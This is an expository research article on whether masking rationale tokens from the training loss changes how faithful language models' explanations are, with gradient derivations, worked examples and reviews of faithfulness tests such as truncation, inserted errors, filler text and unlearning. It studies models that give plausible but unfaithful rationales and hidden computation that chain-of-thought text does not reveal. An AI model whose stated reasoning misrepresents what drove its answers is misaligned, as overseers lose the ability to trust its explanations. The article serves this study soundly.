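# Leaving free-text rationales out of the training loss, and what it does to the faithfulness of a model's explanations

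## Rationales, training losses and the question of faithfulness

A rationale is free text in which a language model states reasons for an answer. The model may write it before the answer, in which case people usually call it a chain of thought, or afterwards. Rationales often improve answers, but many people read them to find out why the model answered as it did. For that, a rationale has to be faithful, meaning that the stated reasons are the ones the answer is actually based on.

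When developers train a model on rationales, they can count the words of the rationale towards the training loss, which is the number that training pushes down, or count only the answer. It is unsettled whether leaving the rationale out of the loss makes a model's explanations more or less faithful, and there are decent arguments both ways.

In natural language inference, for example, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) includes an item with the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The label is contradiction, and a crowd worker gave the reason: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

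### What counts towards the loss

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token in the training text, summed over the tokens. If the next token is "contradiction" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.69 to the loss. At 0.9, it adds about 0.11.

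Loss masking multiplies the loss terms for some tokens by zero. The model still reads the masked tokens, but its predictions of them don't count toward the loss. Developers routinely mask the user's side of a conversation. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gives the standard method, which multiplies the terms for the desired response by one and the rest by zero. The factor can also be between zero and one. According to *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024), OpenAI's fine-tuning service had a setting for the prompt's weight, 0.01 by default, until January 2024. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) treats the weights on prompt and response as separate settings. Masking a rationale applies the same method to part of the model's own output.

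For the item about the stick, four kinds of training differ as follows.

| Training | What the model reads before the answer | What counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only training | the two sentences | "contradiction" |
| Joint supervision | the two sentences, then the rationale | every token of the rationale, and "contradiction" |
| Masked-rationale training | the two sentences, then the rationale | "contradiction" |
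| Training on the marginal likelihood | the two sentences, then each rationale the model might itself write | "contradiction", its probability summed over those rationales |

Mendi and Bent (2026) give a simple example of masked-rationale training in *Why2Speak*. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak up at a given moment in a group conversation. The model's own reasoning stayed in the context, but the loss covered only the final decision. They kept only reasoning that had led to the right decision, to avoid training on reasons written by someone who already knew the answer. For comparison, they also trained a label-only version on the decision alone.

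In marginal-likelihood training, the rationale is latent, meaning that nobody supplies one and each candidate is scored only by how well it supports the answer. The marginal likelihood is the sum of the answer's probabilities under every possible rationale, each weighted by the probability that the model would write that rationale. Training can therefore raise the total by shifting probability towards rationales that make "contradiction" likely, which changes what the model writes even though it has no text to copy. Masked-rationale training has no term for how likely the model was to write the rationale that appears in its context.

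Masking also removes a rationale from the loss only if the masked text contains one. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) test "masked-think", which leaves an empty reasoning block out of the loss. Despite its name, the method is closer to joint supervision, because each training response has an explanation and then the answer after the empty block, and both count towards the loss.

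No known study compares all four conditions on one model with faithfulness as the outcome. The evidence comes from partial comparisons.

### The order of rationale and answer

The table applies to models that write the rationale before the answer. Camburu and colleagues built models for both orders, explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, call them "reasoning" and "rationalization" respectively. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, distinguish a self-rationalising model, which produces both the answer and the rationale, from a pipeline, in which one model writes the rationale and a second, separately trained model answers from it.

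Masked-rationale training is a distinct method only when the rationale comes before the answer. In a model that writes from left to right, the answer depends only on the text before it, so masking a rationale that comes afterwards removes it from training altogether and leaves label-only training. The predict-then-explain model of Camburu and colleagues illustrates this. Its loss gave a weight of α to the label and 1 − α to the explanation, and the part that chose the label never read the explanation. They tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and settled on 0.6. At α = 1, the part that writes explanations would have learned nothing, and the label classifier would have been an ordinary one.

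### Two datasets of human reasons

Much of the older work relies on two collections of human-written rationales. One of them, e-SNLI, is the source of the stick example and adds explanations to the roughly 570,000 sentence pairs of the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset. Workers saw both sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words they thought essential, and then wrote an explanation using some of those words. Camburu and colleagues collected one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair. They graded a sample of 1,000 by hand and estimated an error rate of 9.62%. The dataset is still in use, for example by Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), who train on it in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*.

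Rajani and colleagues built the other collection, CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), on a multiple-choice test called CommonsenseQA. One question is about what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The worker's explanation was "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." CoS-E is far smaller, with 7,610 training questions in its first version and 9,741 in its second, which has five answer choices per question instead of three. Each question has one explanation, written by a worker who could again see the correct answer.

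In both datasets, workers explained why a label is right without seeing any model, so their explanations cannot show why a particular model chose that label. The label can also often be predicted from the explanation alone. A classifier that Camburu and colleagues trained only on the explanations recovered 96.83% of the e-SNLI labels. Wiegreffe and colleagues ran a similar check with T5, a language model from Google, and got 97.67% on e-SNLI but only 68.63% on the second version of CoS-E, where adding the question to the input raised accuracy to 80.84%.

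When the human rationales in e-SNLI are masked, they stay in the model's context but only the label counts toward the loss. The model can then get the loss close to zero by inferring the label from the rationale. After training, it has no human rationale and has to write its own, which no term in the loss trained it to do. Masking therefore makes sense only for models that could already write rationales before this training, which includes current chat models but not the networks of 2018.

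### Other things that go by the name of masking

Papers in this area use the word "masking" for several operations, sometimes within one method. The easiest to confuse with loss masking is blocking attention. Attention lets a model at one position use information from earlier positions, and blocking it cuts chosen connections. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) do both in *CASE*. On training examples where they have altered the rationale or the question, they leave the rationale out of the loss, to teach the model how an answer follows from a given text without teaching it to write the altered texts. When the trained model answers a question, they block attention from the answer tokens to the question, so that the question can affect the answer only through the rationale. Loss masking alone leaves that attention in place, so the model can still answer from the question and ignore the rationale.

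Corrupting the input is nearly the reverse of loss masking. In *Masked Thought*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) replace random tokens of the rationale with a blank placeholder before the model reads it, but the loss still counts the model's prediction of every original token. This raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 41.6% to 47.1%. The method was meant to improve performance in mathematics, not to make explanations more faithful.

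Developers can also hide the rationale from the user or program that judges the output. In the arithmetic experiments in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026), the model earned a reward of one for a numerically correct answer, regardless of its reasoning. A rationale hidden from the grader is still part of the loss, because ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind makes everything the model wrote on a successful attempt more likely, including the rationale.

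### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two properties that earlier work had often conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explains that an explanation can be plausible even when the model is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for that judge.

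They illustrate the gap between plausibility and faithfulness with a case close to joint supervision, in which a text generator learns from human explanations and then explains a model's decisions. Its output will tend to be plausible, but nothing guarantees that it is faithful. They also argue that people cannot fix this by supplying better examples, because anyone who understood the model well enough to write a faithful explanation of its decision would not need the explanation. If that is right, and it is hard to see a way round it for models of any size, then including human-written rationale tokens in the loss trains the model for plausibility. The e-SNLI work did not claim otherwise. A later account of the dataset, in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), leaves open how to verify that the generated explanations describe the model's decision-making.

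Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any explanation would be perfectly faithful, since an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They proposed asking how faithful explanations are, and for which tasks and inputs. The results of training experiments only make sense if we treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

Faithfulness has since split into two notions, which Cheah and colleagues call causal and explanatory faithfulness. A rationale has causal faithfulness if the answer depends on what the rationale says. It has explanatory faithfulness if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer and omits those that did not. The omissions matter because, as *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) argues, an explanation is informative only if it mentions significant factors more often than insignificant ones. A rationale that repeated the entire question would mention every influence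 without showing the reader which parts of the question mattered. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies a similar standard to whole concepts in a question.

A rationale can have explanatory faithfulness without causal faithfulness, or the reverse, as an extended version of an example from Cheah and colleagues shows. Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and a model is asked whether the motive was to be helpful or to take credit. The model answers "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when someone inserts the word "secretly". Suppose the model gives its answer first and then writes that "secretly" suggests Jordan was concealing something. This rationale has explanatory faithfulness because it names the word that changed the answer, but it lacks causal faithfulness because the answer was fixed before the rationale was written. Now suppose the model first writes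 that people who finish a colleague's work usually want recognition, and bases its answer on that sentence, so that replacing it with a sentence about kindness would change the answer. The answer now depends on the rationale, but the rationale never mentions "secretly", the word that pushed the model toward that answer. Jia and colleagues make the corresponding point in formal terms, that an answer can require its rationale while the rationale omits parts of the prompt that mattered.

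### Why masking might help, and why it might hurt

The argument for masking is that, under joint supervision with human rationales, a model lowers its loss by writing what an annotator would have written, whatever the model itself relied on. What it relied on can be crude. Camburu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a classifier which sees only the hypothesis gets 67% of the labels right, helped by words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" that appear mostly in contradictions. Under joint supervision, a model that relies on such cues will still learn to write the explanations an annotator would give. Masking removes that pressure, but it does not undo earlier training, and a current chat model has already learned from an enormous amount of human text what a good justification sounds like.

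The obvious objection to masking is that nothing in the loss ties the rationale to the model's computation. The model can lower an answer-only loss by working straight from the question, and the rationale may then have very little effect on the answer. The loss also has no term that measures how the rationales change as the model's parameters shift. Part of this objection applies to joint supervision too. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a large model could learn to produce labels and to imitate rationales as two separate skills, and they quote a warning from the developers of one such model that it "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation". Still, the rationale loss may be useful. When Camburu and colleagues trained a network on hypotheses alone, it got 66 of 100 test labels right but only about 7 of 100 explanations, so a model that has to produce good explanations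 must at least process the premise, though this doesn't show whether its label also depends on the premise.

These arguments are partly about different kinds of faithfulness. If the rationale in the context is informative, an answer-only loss rewards the model for using it, which should favour causal faithfulness. The loss does not reward the model for naming whatever shaped the rationale, which explanatory faithfulness requires. Wang and colleagues mention that if the rationale alone has to determine the answer, training may produce rationales that simply reveal the answer. Causal faithfulness would then be complete, because the answer would depend entirely on the rationale, but a reader would learn nothing from the rationale about why the model chose that answer.

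## What reaches the rationale when its tokens are masked

Whether masking makes rationales more or less faithful depends on how an answer-only loss affects the part of the model that writes them. Much of that effect can be derived from the loss functions alone.

Suppose a model writes a rationale z before answering a question x, whose correct answer y is known. It produces z with probability p(z|x) and then gives the correct answer with probability p(y|x,z), so the probability of both is p(z|x) p(y|x,z). The same parameters determine both factors. Since x and y are fixed, π(z) will stand for p(z|x) and a(z) for p(y|x,z).

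### The losses and their gradients

In the table, h is a human-written rationale, λ is the weight on the rationale's loss, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest. Each training step moves the parameters in the direction shown in the last column. The marginal likelihood is m = Σ π(z) a(z), over all rationales z. The posterior probability w(z) = π(z) a(z) / m is the share of correct responses that contain rationale z.

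| Training | Loss | Direction of the training step |
|---|---|---|
| Joint supervision on a human rationale | −log a(h) − λ log π(h) | ∇log a(h) + λ ∇log π(h) |
| Masked training on a human rationale | −log a(h) | ∇log a(h) |
| Masked training on the model's own rationales | −log a(z), averaged over π | ∇log a(z), averaged over π |
| Lower bound on the marginal likelihood | −log a(z), averaged over π | ∇log a(z) + log a(z) ∇log π(z), averaged over π |
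| Marginal likelihood | −log m | ∇log a(z) + ∇log π(z), averaged over w |

When the rationale's loss weight λ is 1, joint supervision is the ordinary next-token loss on the rationale and the answer. *MathShikkha* (2026) compares joint supervision with label-only training on mathematics problems in Bangla, and masks the prompt the same way in both conditions so that masking differences don't confound the comparison. *Omne-R1* (2025) describes giving reasoning tokens a smaller weight than other tokens when training a model on multi-step questions. When λ is 0, only the answer term remains, which is masked training on a fixed text.

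Masking the rationale also gives the answer more weight when the loss is averaged over the unmasked tokens. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) average it this way in *EKLAV*, where they train small models to rank search results with a larger model's reasoning in the context. If a 300-token rationale comes before a one-token verdict, the verdict supplies one of 301 loss terms under joint supervision and the only one under masking. An experiment that compares the two therefore changes the weight on both the answer and the rationale.

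When the model writes its own rationales, masked training and the lower bound have the same loss but different gradients. The loss can fall because the model answers better after the rationales it already writes, or because it writes helpful rationales more often. The gradient of Σ π(z) log a(z) has a term for each:

Σ π(z) ∇log a(z) + Σ log a(z) ∇π(z)

Since ∇π(z) = π(z) ∇log π(z), the second sum is the average of log a(z) ∇log π(z), called the score-function term. It works like reinforcement learning in which the reward for writing z is log a(z). Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, so the term raises the probability of rationales that help more than average and lowers the rest. Masked training treats each sampled rationale as fixed text, so it drops this term and keeps only the part of the gradient that improves answers.

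Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, train on the lower bound with both terms, mainly for problems whose answers are hard to check automatically. When they varied the weight on the answer term, values between 0 and 0.01 tended to work for short mathematical answers. Masking does nearly the reverse, giving the answer term full weight and the score-function term none. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) also combines an ordinary loss on the text with a term that rewards a passage of reasoning for making the text after it more likely than other passages do.

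The marginal likelihood predates chain-of-thought prompting. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022) reviews its use with many kinds of hidden structure, and ways to estimate it by sampling when the sum has too many terms. In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) apply it to rationales. They mostly assume that the answer is a fixed function of the rationale, for instance because the rationale ends with "The answer is (a)". Then a(z) is either zero or one whatever the parameters, so ∇log a(z) drops out. Only ∇log π(z) remains, so masking the rationale in this setting would leave nothing to train.

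Joint supervision on human rationales also maximizes a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. For any distribution q over rationales, log m is at least the average over q of log a(z) + log π(z) − log q(z), which is called the evidence lower bound. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025), q is a separate model conditioned on the question and a hint of the answer. Tang and colleagues show that setting q equal to π gives their simpler bound. Suppose instead that q is the distribution of rationales written by annotators who have seen the correct label, as the e-SNLI workers had. This q doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so the gradient of the bound is exactly that of joint supervision with λ = 1. The bound is tight only if the annotators' rationales follow the same distribution as the model's own when it gets the answer right, and there is no reason to expect that. Phan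 and colleagues suspect that a loss on human rationales may put more weight on style than on substance, because specifying the wording of an argument takes far more information than specifying the argument itself.

### A worked example with two rationales

In the earlier example of the adult who holds a stick, suppose the model only ever writes two rationales. It writes the specific rationale, "Holding a stick means the adult is not empty-handed", with probability 0.2, and then answers "contradiction" with probability 0.9. It writes the vague rationale, "Nothing says whether the adult is walking", with probability 0.8, and then answers "contradiction" with probability 0.4.

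The marginal likelihood is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50. Of the responses that end with the correct answer, 36% (0.18 / 0.50) contain the specific rationale and 64% contain the vague one.

A model picks among options by giving each a score, called a logit, and turning the scores into probabilities. The next table shows how strongly training pushes up each of three logits. Under joint supervision, the rationale has a weight of one in the loss. In the last two columns, the answer is either "contradiction" or anything else, with a separate logit after each rationale.

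| Training | Specific rationale | Correct answer after the specific rationale | Correct answer after the vague rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint supervision, human wrote the specific rationale | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Joint supervision, human wrote the vague rationale | −0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Marginal likelihood | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Lower bound | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Masked, human wrote the specific rationale | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
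| Masked, model's own rationales | 0 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

In the first column, the push on the rationale's logit is 1 − π = 1 − 0.2 = 0.80 when a human supplied that specific rationale. Under the marginal likelihood it is w − π = 0.36 − 0.20 = 0.16, so the push depends on how much more common the rationale is among correct responses than among all responses. Under the lower bound it is 0.2 × 0.8 × (log 0.9 − log 0.4), or about 0.13. Under masking it is zero, because no term contains π.

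Joint supervision pushes the model toward whatever rationale the human wrote, by an amount that doesn't depend on whether the rationale helps. If the annotator had written the vague rationale, joint supervision would have made the specific one less likely, even though the specific one leads to the right answer more than twice as often. The marginal likelihood and the lower bound don't use the human-written rationale, so they favour the specific one whichever one the annotator wrote.

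Masked training on the model's own rationales acts almost entirely on the answer after the vague rationale. That rationale is common and usually leads to a wrong answer, so it produces most of the loss, and the only direct way to reduce that loss is to make "contradiction" more likely after it. If this continues, the model will write that nothing indicates whether the adult is walking, which sounds like a reason for "neutral", and then answer "contradiction". Accuracy rises, but the stated reason matches the answer less often. The marginal likelihood pushes the answer in the same direction (0.38), but it also makes the vague rationale rarer.

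Outcome-only reinforcement learning, which gives a reward of one for a correct answer and zero otherwise, maximises m itself. Phan and colleagues note that the gradient is then m times the gradient of log m. The push on the specific rationale is therefore 0.08 here, and questions that the model nearly always gets wrong contribute very little.

### What masking removes and what it leaves

The zeros in the table cover only the direct effect of the loss, and the example gives each probability its own logit. In a real network, training on the answer can affect rationales indirectly.

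Masking certainly removes the direct loss on the rationale's tokens, so the training step no longer raises the rationale's probability merely because it appears in the context. This is useful when the rationale is bad. For example, some chat templates, which lay out a conversation as a single text, insert an empty reasoning block into any response that lacks one. Singh and colleagues point out that answer-only training has to mask this block too, since the model would otherwise learn to write an empty rationale. Twist and colleagues mask such blocks for the same reason.

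The gradient of the answer loss still flows back through the hidden states at the rationale's positions. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer computes at each position, and attention lets later positions use it. The answer therefore draws on hidden states computed at the rationale's positions, and training adjusts the parameters that computed them. Singh and colleagues state that masking a token removes its own loss but does not stop the answer's gradient from passing through its position. The exception is the last layer's output at a rationale position, which is used only to predict the next token.

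Masking the rationale's tokens removes their loss terms, but the gradient from the answer's loss still passes through their positions. Descriptions of masking can obscure this. *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which trains on the answer alone after a stage of joint supervision, describes the reasoning tokens as excluded from gradient computation, but its formula leaves out only their loss terms. To block the gradient, the developer would also have to tell the software to treat the hidden states at those positions as constants.

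These gradients change how the model processes a given rationale. They do not pass through the choice of words, because the words are already in the context and choosing a word is a discrete step that can't be differentiated. Singh and colleagues say that the existence of this path does not establish that the answer depends on rationales the model later writes, or that those rationales are faithful.

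Masking the rationale's tokens from the loss allows their positions to help the model in ways unrelated to what the words mean. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic and on counting variables in code, with irrelevant text, such as a list of animal names, placed before the answer. The text was the same for every question, so it carried no information about any of them, yet many models did better with it, by up to 13 percentage points. In the open model Qwen3-235B, a simple classifier predicted the correct answer better from the hidden states at the filler positions than it could without filler, at least when the filler was animal names.

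This shows that hidden states can hold information about the answer that is absent from the text, though not that the model uses it. Baherwani and colleagues also found that, in one multiplication setting, the benefit of filler persisted when the filler positions could not attend to the question, so it can't have come from computation about that question. They tried to train models to benefit from filler, using reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, but neither method produced a benefit that lasted to test time. An answer-only loss could in principle train a model to use the rationale's positions as working space, but these experiments don't show that it does.

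Shared weights are the remaining route. The parameters that produce the answer also produce the rationale, so a step that changes one changes the other. For a small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, after training on the answer that follows some rationale z′, the change in the log-probability of writing z is approximately

η ∇log π(z) · ∇log a(z′)

The dot product of the two gradients is positive when they point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposing ones. Nothing in the masked loss controls its sign. A step that makes the right answer more likely might also make good rationales more or less likely. The loss wouldn't measure that change, which would show only when the model wrote new rationales.

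Training only a small part of the network does not prevent an answer-only loss from changing the rationale. Mendi and Bent use LoRA, as do Singh and colleagues. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, but those additions are also active while the model writes its rationale. A pipeline with separate models for the rationale and the answer, like the one Wiegreffe and colleagues describe, would avoid this problem, because an answer-only loss on the second model cannot change what the first one writes.

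There is some evidence that training can change a model's rationales through shared weights, even when the loss includes no rationale tokens. Singh and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B to rank tables using only labels, with no rationale in its context. They then let it reason before answering and measured how well the tables it mentioned predicted the correct one, on a scale where zero means no association. The score fell from 0.140 before training to 0.097 after. This measure uses the model's reasoning and the correct answer but not the answer the model gave, so the reasoning must have changed. The comparison covers only one model and one task, and it doesn't measure faithfulness.

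All gradients from the answer loss also shrink as the answer becomes easier to predict. After a rationale z, the gradient on the correct answer's logit has magnitude 1 − a(z), where a(z) is the probability the model assigns to that answer, and the gradients that flow back from it scale in proportion. If a human rationale gives the label away and the model already predicts it with probability 0.97, the magnitude is 0.03, and the hidden states and shared weights get little training. Singh and colleagues raise a related concern about their own data, where the larger model's reasoning often ends by stating the ranking. A low training loss could then mean that the student found the answer in the text rather than reasoned toward it.

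### When the answer comes first

In predict-then-explain order, the model gives the answer with probability p(y|x) and then writes the rationale with probability p(z|x,y). Joint supervision minimises −log p(y|x) − λ log p(z|x,y). Setting λ = 0 leaves only the first term, which is the loss for label-only training.

When the answer comes before the rationale, the latent-variable losses also reduce to the loss on the answer alone. Summing p(y|x) p(z|x,y) over all rationales gives p(y|x), because the rationales' probabilities add up to one. The lower bound reduces to the same loss, because the answer's probability doesn't depend on the rationale that follows. Neither loss therefore trains the model to prefer one rationale over another.

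Shared weights still link the answer and the explanation. Training only on labels can change the explanations a model later writes. When λ is above zero, the gradient of the explanation loss also flows back through the hidden states at the question and the answer. This might make the network represent the question in a way that helps it produce both the answer and the explanation, but it cannot make the answer depend on the explanation.

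### Equal accuracy, unequal loss

Even a loss that trains rationales directly may have the same value for a model whose answers depend on its rationales and one whose answers don't. For example, suppose Model A answers a question correctly with probability 0.95 whatever it writes. On the same question, Model B writes a good rationale with probability 0.9 and a poor one with probability 0.1. It answers correctly with probability 0.99 after the good one and 0.59 after the poor one, so its overall probability of a correct answer is also 0.95.

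Models A and B both have a marginal likelihood of 0.95 (for B, 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59), so training on the marginal likelihood gives them the same loss, and a reward for correct answers gives them the same expected reward. But masked training on the model's own rationales gives model A an expected loss of −log 0.95 = 0.051 and model B an expected loss of −0.9 log 0.99 − 0.1 log 0.59 = 0.062. The loss is lower for model A, whose answers don't depend on which rationale it wrote.

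This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. The expected masked loss is therefore at least −log m, and equals it only when a(z) is the same for every rationale the model writes. At equal marginal likelihood, the loss is lowest when the answers do not vary with the rationale. For modest variation, the excess over −log m is roughly the variance of a(z) divided by 2m², so the same variance adds more to the loss on questions the model often gets wrong. In the stick example, where m is 0.50, the excess is 0.061, compared with 0.011 for model B.

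The lower bound has the same value, so it favors the same model, but its score-function term also lets model B improve by writing the poor rationale less often. Tang and colleagues weaken this preference further by averaging a(z) over several sampled rationales before taking the logarithm. With more samples, the bound gets closer to the marginal likelihood, which scores the two models equally.

This derivation needs several assumptions. The rationales must be sampled from the model being trained, and all of them must be kept for training. The comparison also holds the marginal likelihood equal, but real training changes it. A model that gained enough accuracy by relying on its rationales would have the lower loss. The derivation compares loss values and does not show how training moves between them. With one fixed human rationale per question, there is no average over rationales, so the inequality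 does not apply.

A constant a(z) also doesn't prove that a model's answers are independent of its rationales. Model A's answers might not depend on them at all. Or it might generate only rationales that support the correct answer equally well, but answer differently if someone replaced one with an argument for the opposite conclusion. In that case its rationales would be causally faithful even though a(z) is constant across the ones it generates. The pressure toward constant answers is therefore a reason to worry about causal faithfulness under masking, but a test still has to intervene on the rationale. The comparison has no bearing on explanatory faithfulness.

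### Keeping only rationales that led to correct answers

The filter Mendi and Bent used changes the distribution of rationales by discarding those that led to a wrong decision. If the model samples its answers in proportion to their probabilities, the surviving rationales follow w instead of π. The writer of each rationale didn't know the answer, but the set still depends on the answer because the filter favours rationales that lead to it.

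Training on both the rationale's and the answer's tokens in such a set would give the gradient of the marginal likelihood in the last row of the first table. Masking the rationale keeps only the answer term of that gradient. The filter then has no direct effect on the rationales the model writes, however good the ones that pass are. It only changes which rationales the model is trained to answer from, and in the stick example 64% of those would still be the vague one.

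Filtering also reverses the comparison between the two models. Of model B's correct responses, about 94% contain the good rationale and 6% the poor one. With those weights, its masked loss falls to 0.042, while model A's stays at 0.051. This reversal holds in general because the filtered loss is −(1/m) Σ π(z) a(z) log a(z) and a log a is convex. By Jensen's inequality, at equal marginal likelihood, the filtered loss is therefore lower for answers that vary with the rationale.

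Whether that helps causal faithfulness depends on how the model chose its answers. Suppose the answer is again a two-way choice and the model always gives the more likely option. Then both of model B's rationales lead to the correct answer every time, since 0.99 and 0.59 are both above one half. The filter removes nothing, the loss goes back to 0.062, and model A has the advantage again.

The reversal also assumes that each model learns from its own current rationales. Mendi and Bent collected theirs only once, from the base model, so after the first updates the rationales no longer match the distribution of the model being trained. From then on, the loss is lowest when the model answers correctly with near certainty after every rationale in the set, whether the rationale was strong or reached the right answer by luck. The set contains no examples of what to do after a rationale that leads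 to the wrong answer.

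## How faithfulness is measured

Two models can have the same loss even though one bases its answers on its rationales and the other ignores them. To tell such models apart, researchers change the rationale, the question or the model itself, and see what happens to the answer or the explanation. They cannot check the results directly, because there is no independent record of how a model reached its answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues called this a key limitation of their tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), and it applies to later tests too.

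Masked-rationale training could produce a model that ignores its rationale, one that uses a rationale that includes everything important, or one that uses a rationale that omits something important. Most tests can distinguish only two of these three outcomes.

### Cutting and corrupting the rationale

The most direct test of causal faithfulness is to alter the rationale and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight multiple-choice tests. They sampled 100 rationales for each question, truncated each one after every sentence in turn, and asked for an answer each time. They then plotted how often the answer matched the one given after the complete rationale. Their summary score is the area over this curve, which is zero if truncation never changes the answer.

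Scores ranged from 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, to 0.02 on ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions. The rationale changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three tests with the lowest scores. How much the answers depended on the rationale had little to do with how much the rationale improved accuracy. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, had the second-highest score (0.26), although rationales raised accuracy there by only one percentage point.

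They also had another model put a mistake into one sentence of the rationale and let the assistant continue from there. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. The other model changed 24% to 20%. The assistant then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the choices, and picked 4.67%. On this test, too, AQuA scored highest (0.52) and ARC Easy lowest (0.07).

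Two more tests checked for computation that the words of a rationale don't reveal. Accuracy was no higher with rows of dots in place of the rationale than with no rationale, and rewording the rationale barely changed accuracy. The result with dots is now dated because Baherwani and colleagues found in 2026 that irrelevant text before the answer helped many newer models.

A model that uses its rationale can still score low on a truncation test if it can work out the missing steps itself. Lanham and colleagues found that on seven of the eight tasks, having a rationale changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. This complicates any comparison of a model before and after masked training. If the training makes the model better at answering directly, removing the rationale will change fewer answers, even if the model uses its rationales as much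 as before when it has them.

### A control for the format

Cutting a rationale short removes some of its content, but it also gives the model an input unlike those it normally answers from. Mendi and Bent tried to separate these effects in the task where Qwen3-8B decides whether to speak in a conversation. Without any reasoning, the base model almost always spoke, including at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Anything that disrupts the reasoning could therefore push the model towards speaking, regardless of what the reasoning contained.

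Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler of matching length changed 40.3%. Filler contains no reasoning, so much of its effect must come from disrupting the format, which truncation also does. Someone who ran only the truncation test would have attributed the whole 27.7% to missing content.

Mendi and Bent attribute the 12.6-percentage-point difference between the two rates to content, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 7 × 10⁻⁸). But in their appendix, they describe the filler both as replacing the removed half of the reasoning and as replacing all of it. The difference measures the effect of content only if the filler replaced all of the reasoning, because then the truncated version keeps half of the real reasoning while the filler version keeps none. If both versions kept the first half, the difference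 would show only that the filler itself does some harm.

Nearly all the changes were from silence to speaking, so decisions to speak were unlikely to change. A low rate of change among those decisions is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning didn't matter.

The control's result also varies a lot between training runs. Three reinforcement-learning runs with the same reward for correct decisions gave differences of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Researchers therefore need several runs of each training method to compare two methods, and more test questions can't make up for having only one run. Mendi and Bent report this control for the base model and the models they trained with reinforcement learning, but not for the masked version.

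### Self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) object that many tests of this kind measure self-consistency, or how well a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness to its internal process. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) take up this objection in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. A model may reconstruct a step deleted from the text, because it still has the underlying knowledge, and so give the same answer. It may also follow an inserted mistake even when it has the knowledge to correct it.

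This is a strong objection to treating such scores as a measure of how the model reasons, but a weaker objection to using them to measure causal faithfulness, for which editing the text is the right intervention.

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each part of the question contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. They present this as a measure of self-consistency too. Wiegreffe and colleagues' earlier association tests use a similar idea. A model that ignores its rationale can score well on CC-SHAP if the same words in the question strongly influence both outputs. An incomplete rationale can also score well. In the example about Jordan staying late at the office, "secretly" may strongly influence both the rationale and the answer even though the rationale never mentions it.

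### Unlearning a step

Tutek and colleagues answer the objection by changing the model's parameters instead of the text. For each sentence of a rationale, they separately fine-tune the model to make that sentence's content words less likely, while keeping the model's predictions on sentences from other rationales close to the original. They then ask the question again, this time without letting the model write a rationale. If the answer changes, they conclude that the original answer relied on what the sentence stated.

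One of their scores is the percentage of rationales for which unlearning at least one sentence changes the model's answer. The other, calculated for a single sentence, is the probability of the original answer before unlearning minus its probability afterwards. They also check that unlearning made the sentence less likely and left the model's answers to 20 other questions mostly unchanged.

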